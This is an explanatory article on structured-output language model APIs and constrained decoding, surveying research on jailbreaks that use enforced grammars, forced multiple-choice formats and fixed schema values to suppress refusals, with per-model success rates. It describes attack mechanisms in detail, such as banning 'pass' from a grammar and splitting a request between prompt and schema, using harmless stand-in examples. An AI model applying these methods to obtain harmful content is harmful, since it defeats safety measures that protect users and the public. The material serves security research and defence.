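# Harmful and malformed output from structured-output language model APIs: how it is induced and how it is tested

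## What structured-output APIs do and how their output can fail

A structured-output API lets a program send a request to a language model and get back data in a fixed format. The models are the same ones that run chatbots. A person reading a chatbot's answer can overlook an odd phrase or a missing detail, but structured output goes to another program, which acts on the values in it, for instance by filing a record or sending an email. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell structured-output APIs for their models.

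Structured output can fail in two largely unrelated ways. It can match the required format but contain harmful content, or it can violate the format and break the software that depends on it. Both failures stem from how a model generates text.

### How a model generates text

A language model works in tokens, which are short strings: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. In notation close to that of Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, the probability that the next token is *v* is

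$$p(y_t = v \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{\exp(s_t(v))}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(s_t(u))}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the sequence of tokens generated before step *t*, *V* is the vocabulary, and *s<sub>t</sub>*(*v*) is the logit of token *v* at step *t*. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. The serving software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs a special token that marks the end. Developers can set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the exponential. A low temperature raises the probability of the most likely tokens.

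A language model computes token probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero, so even a good model can produce a stray bracket or a chatty preamble unless a sampling setting excludes unlikely tokens. A person can read the temperature from either "about 18 degrees" or "London: 18°C", but a program that looks for a number in a field named `temperature` finds it in neither. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) traces the demand for structured output to this mismatch between programs that consume the output and a probabilistic generator that does not guarantee its structure. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the usual faults as invalid syntax, missing fields and values of the wrong type. If one reply in a thousand has such a fault, a service that makes a million calls a day has a thousand crashes to handle.

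### A weather lookup from schema to result

The format in question is nearly always JSON, a plain-text notation in which curly brackets enclose named fields and their values. To tell the model and the serving software which fields to expect, the developer writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values of an output. The usual language for this is JSON Schema. Its keywords can fix the type of a field, the length of a list or the pattern that a string must match. Here is a schema for a weather function, modelled on an example in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*:

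```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up the current temperature in one city",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "unit": { "type": "string", "enum": ["C", "F"] }
    },
    "required": ["city", "unit"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The output must have exactly two fields, `city` and `unit`. `city` can hold any string. `unit` has an `enum`, a closed list of values, so it can hold only C or F.

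Suppose a user of a travel app asks how warm it is in London. The app sends the question and the schema to the API, which returns the name `get_weather` with the arguments `{"city": "London", "unit": "C"}`. This is a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments for a program to execute. The application runs the function, not the model. According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the application must check whether the reply contains a call, extract the name and arguments, and run the matching function. The function returns 18, the app passes that number back to the model, and the model writes an answer for the user.

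The output boundary is the point at which model output passes to a program that parses it and acts on it. A value such as "London" is text before the boundary, but after it the value may become a database search key or part of a web address, where an odd value can do whatever the receiving code allows. The boundary is easy to overlook because libraries hide it. Google's Python library, for example, can detect a function call, run the corresponding Python function and return the result to the model without any intervening code from the developer. Where parsing happens depends on the API. According to APIYI, a reseller of model access, OpenAI's API delivers tool arguments as a JSON string that the application still has to parse, while Google's delivers an object that is ready to use.

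### Four interfaces

Developers have four ways of getting JSON out of a model, and these differ in how much the API enforces.

The oldest way to get structured output is to ask for JSON in the prompt. This can be used with any model, but nothing forces the output to be valid JSON or to match the schema. Geng and colleagues tried it with a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which did acceptably on easy and medium schemas and much worse on hard ones. A current flagship model would surely do better, but its output still wouldn't be guaranteed to match the schema.

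JSON mode guarantees valid JSON syntax but doesn't control which fields the output contains. The weather app might receive `{"answer": "mild"}`, which parses without error but contains no temperature. OpenAI's JSON mode requires the developer to ask for JSON somewhere in the conversation, because the model may otherwise output whitespace until it reaches its length limit. The API returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the context.

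Schema-enforced output holds the reply to the developer's own schema. OpenAI recommends it over JSON mode wherever the model supports it.

Tool calling applies the same idea to a function name and its arguments, and API settings also control whether the model must call a tool. Under automatic choice, the model can reply with a call or ordinary text. A forced tool call is an API setting that requires the model to call a tool instead of answering in plain text. Google names its modes AUTO, ANY (the forced one), NONE and VALIDATED. In VALIDATED mode, the model may still answer in text, but any call it makes must fit the schema. APIYI lists OpenAI's corresponding values as `auto`, `required` and `none`. ExamLab's exam-preparation page *Structured Output with Tool Use and JSON Schemas* describes forcing Anthropic's model Claude to call a particular tool.

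The table summarizes the companies' documentation, including Google's *Structured outputs*. Its information on forced calls for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from those two outside pages.

| Interface | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON in the prompt | Possible with any model | Possible with any model | Possible with any model |
| JSON mode, no schema | Yes (`json_object`) | Not among its two structured-output features | Documentation pairs the JSON setting with a schema |
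| Schema-enforced output | Yes (`json_schema`) | Yes (`output_config.format`) | Yes (`response_format` with a schema) |
| Tool arguments held to the schema | With `strict: true` | With `strict: true` | In VALIDATED and ANY modes |
| Forced tool call | `required` | Through `tool_choice` | ANY |

Enforcement is optional for tools, and many applications will enable it for only some of them. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and advises developers with many tools to make strict only those where a violation causes real problems.

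### Constrained decoding

Enforcement relies on constrained decoding, which gives probability zero to every token that would break the grammar. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. Software called a grammar engine compiles the schema into a grammar before generation starts, then works out which tokens may come next at each step. Anthropic documents this procedure for its own API and caches each compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, described the same preprocessing in 2024, with the schema converted into a context-free grammar, a kind whose rules can nest inside one another as JSON objects do. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the internal designs at OpenAI and Google are otherwise not public. Outsiders can inspect the mechanism in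 open-source engines such as XGrammar and Outlines.

In symbols, the engine supplies a mask *m<sub>t</sub>*, which has one entry per token, and the softmax from before becomes

$$\tilde{p}(y_t = v \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{m_t(v)\,\exp(s_t(v))}{\sum_{u \in V} m_t(u)\,\exp(s_t(u))}$$

Here *m<sub>t</sub>*(*v*) is 1 if the output so far, with *v* added, can still be completed into a string the grammar allows, and 0 otherwise. The tilde on *p* marks the distribution after masking. The sum over *u* still covers the whole vocabulary, but only allowed tokens contribute to it. Implementations usually get the same effect by setting the logits of disallowed tokens to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

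Suppose a model has written `"unit": "` and must fill in the value. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Celsius", 0.27 to "C", 0.09 to "F" and 0.04 to everything else, but the schema allows only C and F. The mask removes the other options, which hold 0.64 of the probability, and the engine divides the remaining probabilities by 0.36, giving 0.75 for C and 0.25 for F. C is still three times as likely as F, but the model's first choice is no longer available. The engine would rescale the probabilities in the same way if C and F had started with only a thousandth of the probability between them. An enforced format can therefore remove a refusal, because the mask also blocks the opening tokens of "I can't help with that" when the schema doesn't allow them.

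The end marker is subject to the mask as well, so the model cannot stop before the object is complete.

The mask restricts some fields more than others. The model has only two options for `unit`, but almost any token is allowed in `city` after the opening quotation mark, because JSON Schema's `string` type accepts nearly any text. The grammar fixes the brackets, field names and lists of allowed values, while the model chooses the text inside free-text strings. The order of the fields is also fixed. OpenAI's models follow the order in the schema, and Anthropic's do the same except that they put required fields before optional ones. Since each token depends on the ones before it, whoever writes the schema has some influence over the content as well as the layout.

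The guarantee that output will match a schema depends on how well the schema is translated into a grammar. Geng and colleagues tested six frameworks, including OpenAI's and Google's, on almost 10,000 real-world schemas, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. The two commercial systems supported the fewest schemas in nearly every part of the collection, but they complied very reliably with those they accepted. Geng and colleagues attribute this to a conservative strategy in which providers implement the parts of JSON Schema they can support well and reject the rest. Anthropic's current limits are consistent with this strategy, since its API returns an error for recursive schemas and numerical ranges.

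In some cases, the API signals that its output may not match the schema. A reply that reaches the length limit can stop in the middle of an object. A refusal, in which the model declines a request, usually in natural language, may not match the schema either. OpenAI has provided a separate `refusal` value for this case since *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, and Anthropic signals it with its own stop reason. An application has to check for these signals before parsing the output.

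### Valid format and harmful content

The mask depends on the grammar and the characters written so far, not on what the text means, so an abusive sentence inside a string field passes as easily as a city name. Ordinary errors pass for the same reason, and the providers warn about them. OpenAI says that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes", and Google tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

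Format and content therefore vary independently. For the harmful column below, imagine a customer-service program whose schema has a single string field called `reply`.

| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid format** | `{"city": "London", "unit": "C"}` | `{"reply": "Only an idiot would buy this phone."}` |
| **Invalid format** | `{"city": "London", "unit":` | `{"reply": "Only an idiot would buy` |

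A parser raises an error on both entries in the bottom row. The worst result is usually a crash or a retry, although the broken insult may still appear in a log or an error message. The insult in the top right cell parses without error, so the software works as designed and delivers it to the customer. Some programs try to repair broken JSON by closing open quotation marks and brackets, and a successful repair would turn the truncated insult into valid output.

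A validator can check format mechanically, but judging whether an output is harmful often requires knowing what the application will do with it. One of Google's examples is a thermostat function whose only argument is a temperature, declared as a number without limits. A call that sets it to 60°C is valid. The call has no effect if the function is a mock-up in a tutorial, but it is dangerous if the function controls the heating in a nursery. A stricter schema would help with OpenAI's and Google's APIs, whose versions of JSON Schema include minimum and maximum values. Anthropic's version leaves them out, so the application has to check the range itself. Numerical limits can't prevent harmful text, such as an insult.

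### Who causes a failure

Some failures come from the API client, the person or company that sends the request and writes the schema. The client also controls the prompt, the tool definitions and the choice between automatic and forced calls. Zhang and colleagues showed that a client can attack the provider's safety measures by misusing the schema itself to obtain content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce.

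Other attacks come from a third party whose text the model reads. Google lets developers combine schema-enforced output with web search and a tool that reads web addresses, so a request for a football result as a JSON object may draw on pages written by strangers. Emails, uploaded documents and the results of earlier tool calls also bring in outside text. A customer who types into a developer's application counts as a third party too, since he supplies text but has no control over the schema. A third party cannot change the format, but it can try to influence what goes into the fields or which tool the model calls. The victim is then typically the client or the client's users.

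These failures are often accidental. A developer may set the length limit too low, or the input may have nothing to do with the schema, so the model makes up values to fill the required fields. OpenAI warns about mismatched input and suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values when the input does not fit the schema. According to Willison, Sanders mentioned a rarer failure in which the model gets stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

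Weaponisation means that the API client or a third party deliberately uses a failure. The failure can be the same as one that happens by accident. For example, a long document may push a summary past its length limit, so that the object comes back without its closing bracket. The parser then fails in the same way whether or not the document's author intended to exceed the limit.

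## How an enforced format removes the model's refusal

An ordinary grammar for Python or JSON can block a refusal even though it contains nothing harmful. Models learn to refuse in sentences, and such a grammar doesn't allow a sentence where a refusal normally begins.

### Refusals as sentences

Companies train models to decline harmful requests partly on example answers, where the safe answer is usually a short piece of prose. The resulting refusals can be very uniform. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

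A model's refusal depends largely on its opening words. Qi and colleagues took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, and forced each reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a sentence starting this way rarely ends in compliance, so safety training can succeed by making a few opening words likely and changing little else. When Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models token by token on harmful answers, most of the difference was in the first few tokens. They also gave the trained models the beginning of a harmful answer, and the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

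This happens partly because training data almost never shows a model starting to comply and then refusing. People don't write example answers that way, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which seldom start harmfully once it has learned the stock refusal openings. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal follow so predictably from the earlier ones that the model learns little from them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites another team's finding that the first refusal token typically falls within the first 20 tokens of the output.

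Refusal also depends partly on whether a harmful request is phrased as a command, according to *Mood Matters* (2026). In safety-trained models, amplifying an internal feature that encodes command phrasing led to refusals of harmful requests phrased in other ways, and suppressing it removed some refusals of commands. This result concerns the grammar of the input, not the output, but it also suggests that models learn to refuse in familiar forms more than they learn a general rule about harm.

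### One masked step

Take a harmless stand-in for a forbidden request. A phone shop has trained its assistant to decline when anyone asks for a Python function that prints insults at customers. A user asks for one anyway and attaches a small grammar that allows only comments, imports and function definitions. The probabilities for the first token, all invented, might look like this:

| First token | What it would begin | Before the mask | After the mask |
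|---|---|---|---|
| `I` | "I can't help with that" | 0.80 | 0 |
| `Sorry` | "Sorry, but I can't" | 0.15 | 0 |
| `def` | A function | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| `import` | A line that loads a library | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| `#` | A comment | 0.004 | 0.08 |

The two refusal tokens have a combined probability of 0.95, so without the grammar the user gets a refusal 19 times out of 20. Masking them scales the remaining 0.05 up to 1, which multiplies the probability of each remaining token by 20. The probability that the reply starts with `def` therefore rises from 0.04 to 0.8.

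The size of this distortion has a simple formula. Write *Z* for the total probability of the allowed tokens, here 0.05. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the masked distribution and the original one is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,p) = \sum_{v\ \text{allowed}} \frac{p(v)}{Z}\,\log\frac{p(v)/Z}{p(v)} = -\log Z$$

With natural logarithms, this gives about 3.0 for the insult function and 1.0 for the Celsius example in the previous section, where the allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.36. So the more likely a model was to refuse, the further the mask moves the output from the model's own distribution. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites a paper by Reddy and colleagues for the same dependence on the allowed probability.

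After `def`, the model is continuing a program. Its refusal training may have changed very little about how it does that, and the most likely continuation may well be the program the user asked for. The model could still write a function that prints a compliment instead, because the mask doesn't determine what the function does.

A complete Python grammar allows more than the one in the example. `I` is a legal variable name in Python, so the mask would allow it and block the next token, since "I can't" is not valid code. Python also accepts any sentence inside a comment or a quoted string, so a model could refuse there, but it would first have to produce a `#` or a quotation mark, and ordinary refusals don't start with either.

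### The grammar attack on ten models

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, turned this effect into an attack, which they named CodeSpear, and published it in June 2026. They state the mechanism in terms of sets. If *R* is the set of refusals a model has learned and *L*(*G*) is the set of strings that grammar *G* allows, then

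$$R \cap L(G) = \varnothing \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{refusal}) = 0$$

The attacker sends a harmful coding request with a standard Python grammar, through an interface that the provider or the serving software already offers. The attack doesn't require clever wording or access to the model's weights.

Zhang, Lu and Li took their requests from two collections of malicious coding tasks, 182 from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. To measure the effect of the grammar alone, they left out the versions wrapped in jailbreak templates, which are texts written to keep a model from refusing. They ran five models on their own machines (four from the Qwen2.5 family and LLaMA3-8B) and five more through commercial APIs: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. They repeated each experiment three times and used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge the outputs.

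The averages below cover both collections. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge classified the model's output as harmful. Malicious rate, a stricter measure, is the share for which the code carries out the request.

| | ASR, no grammar | ASR, Python grammar | Malicious rate, no grammar | Malicious rate, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
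| Five API models | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

Compliance rose by 45 points for the API models and 27 points for the local models. Most of that difference arises because the local models already complied with more than half of the requests without a grammar, which left fewer refusals for the grammar to remove. As a share of the requests that had failed without a grammar, the net gain was 60% for the local models and 58% for the API models.

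The grammar's effect varies widely between models. On RMCBench, it raised MiniMax-M2.7 from 20.3% to 85.5% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 26.9% to 82.8%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 74.2% to 85.5%, and LLaMA3-8B only from 60.3% to 63.4%. The last two results are weak evidence about removed refusals, because neither model refused much without the grammar. The API models are the better test, and all of them showed a large increase.

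Zhang, Lu and Li's attack raised the ASR more than the known methods they compared it with. The best of those methods, which disguises a request as a commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a code change), added 16 points to the average ASR on local models and 18 on API models. Their attack also works with languages other than Python. Grammars for Python, C++ and Java each raised the ASR of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from well under 40% to more than 70%.

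Zhang, Lu and Li tested the explanation more directly by giving three of the local models extra safety training in which the preferred answer was always a refusal in prose. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this cut the average ASR without a grammar from 28.4% to 5.4%. Under the Python grammar, the ASR fell only from 83.1% to 77.4%. This is consistent with the model having learned to refuse only in sentences.

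The same training did lower the ASR of the other two models under the grammar, from 84.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.7% to 46.6% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of what they learned from prose refusals evidently carried over to code. Zhang, Lu and Li describe existing safety training as almost exclusively grounded in natural language, which seems too strong for these two models. The grammar still removed much of the protection, and training on harmless code as the preferred answer restored far more of it.

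### Harmful-looking code and working code

A program can look malicious but accomplish nothing, for example if it has a function with an alarming name and no useful body, or carries out only one step of a five-step task. The attack success rate (ASR) can include such programs, because Zhang, Lu and Li count code that implements any part of the malicious request as a success. The malicious rate is meant to exclude them.

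Without a grammar, GPT-5 had an ASR of 31.9% on MalwareBench but a malicious rate of only 4.1%. The judge classified nearly a third of the replies as harmful, but very few as doing what the request asked. With the grammar, the ASR was 50.1% and the malicious rate was 19.1%. Averaged over the five API models, the malicious rate on MalwareBench rose from 2.6% to 26.1%. The grammar therefore increased the share of replies that did what the request asked, not just the share that contained harmful-looking fragments.

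LLaMA3-8B's attack success rate (ASR) on MalwareBench rose by 21 percentage points under the grammar, but its malicious rate fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. The model produced more code that the judge considered harmful, but less that met the request. A plausible reason is that a weak model writes worse programs when the grammar pushes it away from the text it would have written.

The malicious rate comes from a language model that reads the code and judges whether it matches the request, without running it. Code that fits the grammar can still crash or call a missing function, so the 36.6% for API models is best read as the share of requests for which the code appeared to do what was asked.

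### GPT-5's empty programs

The ASR of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed near 50% under the Python grammar, lower than for the other API models. When Zhang, Lu and Li looked at individual cases, they found that both models often answered with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. In the phone-shop example, the reply would be:

```python
def insult_customer():
    pass
```

Answering with `pass` amounts to a refusal in code, since it satisfies the grammar but gives the user nothing. However, whoever writes the grammar can remove that keyword. When Zhang, Lu and Li changed the grammar to exclude `pass`, GPT-5's ASR on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%, and its malicious rate rose from 44.0% to 53.7%. GPT-5-mini's ASR rose from 53.5% to 63.8%.

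Excluding `pass` from the grammar barely limits an attacker, because working programs seldom need it. The attacker could exclude a refusal written in a comment just as easily. But banning loops or function calls would hinder malicious programs, which need them as much as harmless ones do. A model that answered with varied, harmless code would therefore be much harder to force into compliance by editing the grammar.

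GPT-5 remained partly safe without the keyword. Under the tighter grammar, the judge found no harmful content in its responses to about 30% of the RMCBench requests. On MalwareBench, the malicious rate rose only from 19.1% to 22.5%.

### Multiple choice without a mask

A prompt can have a similar effect without constrained decoding. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned harmful questions into multiple-choice questions in which all four options were harmful and none allowed the model to decline. A harmless analogue would be asking the phone shop's assistant which of four insults would upset a customer most.

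They wrote 300 such questions in Chinese, translated them into English and tested 14 models, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode. Each question appeared in seven versions, starting with the bare question. Later versions added the options, labelled the task as multiple choice, told the model to pick the likeliest option and then asked for reasons. The final two also asked for a concrete procedure and for a better method if the model had one. Compliance generally peaked at the fifth version, which asked for a choice and reasons. The table compares that version with the bare question for some of the models, and the averages come from the published per-model results.

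| Model | Chinese: bare question | Chinese: choice with reasons | English: bare question | English: choice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.7% | 65.7% | 1.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 1.3% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 94.0% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
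| Average of all 15 settings | 5.0% | 56.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% |

Most of the models refused nearly every bare question but answered many of the same questions in multiple-choice form. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 largely kept refusing in that form. Mistral-7B often answered the bare questions too, so its multiple-choice answers are harder to attribute to the format.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did much worse when Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each generate 300 more questions in Chinese. On the GPT-5 set, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.7% against GPT-5 itself. The forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's rate on this set rose from 5.3% for the bare question to 59.7% when the options were added without an instruction to choose. Chen and colleagues allow that wording, directness and borderline content may have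 contributed. One of the successful attacks on GPT-5 that they publish, with details removed, asks how to avoid paying a promised incentive, which is dishonest but much less harmful than malware.

Several control experiments help to separate the causes, with results for the fifth version of the prompt:

- Without the options, GPT-4o's rate on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. Without the request for reasons, it hardly moved, at 30.0%.
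- With harmless options in place of the harmful ones, four models still chose an answer, but the share of seriously harmful replies fell from between 27% and 71% to 2% or less.
- With a fifth option that read "I refuse to answer", DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 96.7% to 6.7% on the English questions and Qwen3-Max from 66.0% to 1.0%. Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

The harmful options matter a great deal because they put dangerous content into the prompt and leave the model to compare and explain it. For several models, it also matters that they have no accepted way to decline. Chen and colleagues suggest that deployed systems include a value such as "unsafe" or "escalate to human review" among the permitted answers.

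Asking for still more detail often made models refuse again. On the Chinese questions, adding a request for a concrete procedure lowered the average rate by 21.4 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 78.0% to 6.0%. Perhaps a request for a procedure looks more like the open questions that models have learned to refuse.

### Where the refusal disappears

In constrained decoding, the model may assign a high probability to refusing, which the engine then masks out. In the insult example, `I` has a probability of 0.80 before the mask is applied. A multiple-choice prompt leaves every token available, so it must work by changing the probabilities. The model can still reject all four options in its own words. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33.3% of cases when Chen and colleagues gave it the refusal option, and picked that option in only 2.0%.

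Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, examined the internals of two small models to see how an enforced format removes refusal. They used WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made an open version of each question by removing the options. Unlike Chen's questions, these have one correct answer. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions. In the multiple-choice version, the most probable next token was nearly always an answer letter, even for questions that the model usually refused in open form.

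A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Epifantsev and colleagues estimated which token was most probable at each layer. With open questions, the probability of a refusal token in Llama-3.1-8B grew gradually from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter quickly became the most probable token between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. They also measured how closely the model's activations aligned with a "refusal direction", a pattern that separates refused prompts from answered ones. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 on this measure and plainly harmful ones 0.34. Questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form.

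Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In a test of cause and effect, disabling the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of the refusal token from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is decent evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but a probability of 0.05 is far too low to restore the refusal. The effects were weaker in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

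If the finding holds for larger models, a provider that inspected the probabilities before masking could see that a refusal was about to begin, but there might be no such sign with a multiple-choice prompt. *Fake Alignment* (2023) had already reported that models with nearly perfect scores on open-ended safety questions sometimes did poorly on multiple-choice ones.

### How far to trust the judges

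Nearly all of these rates are based on labels assigned by language models. Zhang, Lu and Li checked 100 random responses by hand and agreed with their judge on 87% of the attack success labels and 85% of the malicious-rate labels. Chen and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, three differently worded prompts and settled disagreements themselves. Its labels matched human labels on 96.0% of 300 outputs.

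The stricter measure, which counts only seriously harmful replies, is looser than its definition suggests. The definition requires something like executable steps or a concrete procedure. Under its instructions, however, the judge can also accept a logical reason in support of the harmful option, and the fifth version of the prompt includes an explicit request for reasons. This probably helps explain why the average for seriously harmful replies in Chinese, 53.4%, is so close to the ordinary ASR of 56.3%.

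*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a wider reason to be cautious about automatic safety judges. It tested four widely used judges against 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Attacks produce odd text, unlike the text developers use to validate their judges. However, the human labellers saw only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. None of the attacks enforced a grammar, and neither DeepSeek-V4-Flash nor GPT-4o was among the judges, so the result doesn't apply directly here.

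A rough calculation suggests that such errors could explain some of the increases under the grammar, but not all. Suppose the judge wrongly marked 13 of every 100 replies as harmful under the grammar and made no mistakes without it. The average ASR for API models would drop from 67.4% to about 54%, still more than twice the 22.0% without a grammar. LLaMA3-8B's three-point rise on RMCBench would disappear. The true error rate under the grammar could also be higher than 13%, since Zhang, Lu and Li give only one agreement figure for all their responses.

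The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated intent and compliance, so they could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. Better agreement with human labels would therefore not show whether the code works.

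## Harmful requests carried by the schema instead of the prompt

In the attacks described so far, the harmful request was in the prompt, where a filter could read it. A client can put the request in the schema instead, because parts of the schema end up in the model's output.

### Fixed values as input

Suppose the phone shop wants every reply to open with the same greeting. Its schema has a field called `greeting`, whose only allowed value is "Ahoy, matey!", followed by a free-text field called `reply`. A customer asks when the shop opens. In `greeting`, the mask allows only the characters of that value, so the model writes it, however unlikely it was. In `reply`, the model can write almost anything, but its text so far includes a pirate greeting, so it may well continue with "We open at nine, me hearties", even though the prompt never mentioned pirates.

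Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the fixed value and *y* the free text after it. Leaving out the brackets and field names, the probability of the output without the schema and then with it is

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c) \qquad \tilde p(c, y \mid x) = 1 \cdot p(y \mid x, c)$$

The schema sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the model continues as it would if it had generated the greeting itself. The KL divergence from the model's own distribution is −log *p*(*c* | *x*). This is about 13.8 for a greeting that the model had a one-in-a-million chance of generating, compared with 3.0 for the insult function in the previous section.

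Developers use fixed values for ordinary purposes, such as setting a version number or a record type, so an API can't simply ban them. Some APIs have offered a cruder form of this control called prefilling, where the client writes the first words of the model's reply. A schema can fix text in several places, even after the model has generated some of the reply.

An attacker writes the harmful request into a fixed value in the schema, so the prompt can be a bland request to fill in a form. The attacker is usually the API client. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues also mention malicious tools and shared systems in which one party's tool definition reaches another party's model. In those cases, a third party controls part of the schema.

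### Results without a schema guard

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published the first version of this attack in *Output Constraints as Attack Surface* in March 2025. The version for CCS 2026, a computer-security conference, covers 13 models, from small open ones such as Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't test every attack on every model. The researchers took harmful requests from standard benchmarks, moved each one into a schema, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table compares direct requests with the simplest attack, which uses fixed values, when no guard inspects the schema.

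| Benchmark | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: fixed value | GPT-4o-mini: direct | GPT-4o-mini: fixed value | Gemini 2.0 Flash: direct | Gemini 2.0 Flash: fixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.2% | 100.0% | 2.1% | 99.0% | 17.5% | 95.8% |
| HarmBench | 26.0% | 100.0% | 44.0% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 92.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 100.0% | 14.0% | 97.0% | 22.0% | 92.0% |
| SorryBench | 33.9% | 96.4% | 42.5% | 96.4% | 29.3% | 89.5% |
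| StrongREJECT | 5.1% | 99.4% | 8.9% | 98.1% | 6.0% | 81.2% |

The largest increase was on AdvBench, from 1.2% to 100%. The schema added less on SorryBench because GPT-4o already complied with a third of the direct requests. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded at least 95.8% of the time on nine models, including five small or mid-sized open ones. It succeeded somewhat less often on the older Llama-3-8B, at 84% of 50 requests.

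The output of this attack always contains the harmful request that the schema dictated, and a careless judge could mistake that request for the model's own contribution. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as a success only if it contains specific harmful content, which should exclude replies that merely echo the request. Their first version also used the StrongREJECT score, which is lower for vague or unconvincing answers. A variant of the attack averaged 82.6% on that score and 96.2% on plain ASR, so most of the replies had some substance.

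A more elaborate attack, DictAttack, splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful alone. Without a guard, its average ASR over the same five benchmarks was 94.3% for GPT-5, 94.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, 97.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 99.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results table for these four models has no figures for direct requests, so it doesn't show how much the attack raised the ASR.

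DictAttack depends on the model to put the two parts together, because the mask can't. The attack averaged 86.4% on GPT-4o-mini but scored only 24% on 50 requests to Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score to weak reasoning, not to refusals. A more capable model is an easier target for this attack, and its answers are likely to be more useful to the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, DictAttack had a StrongREJECT score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for the best of three prompt-only attacks.

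To check whether a flaw in one piece of software explained the results for fixed values, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with two serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, and two grammar engines, XGrammar and Outlines. The success rate hardly changed. It was slightly lower with Outlines, which sometimes produced empty output or repeated whitespace, and these counted as failed attacks. This is only one small model, but a grammar engine is supposed to force the model to write fixed values, so there is little reason to expect the choice of engine to matter.

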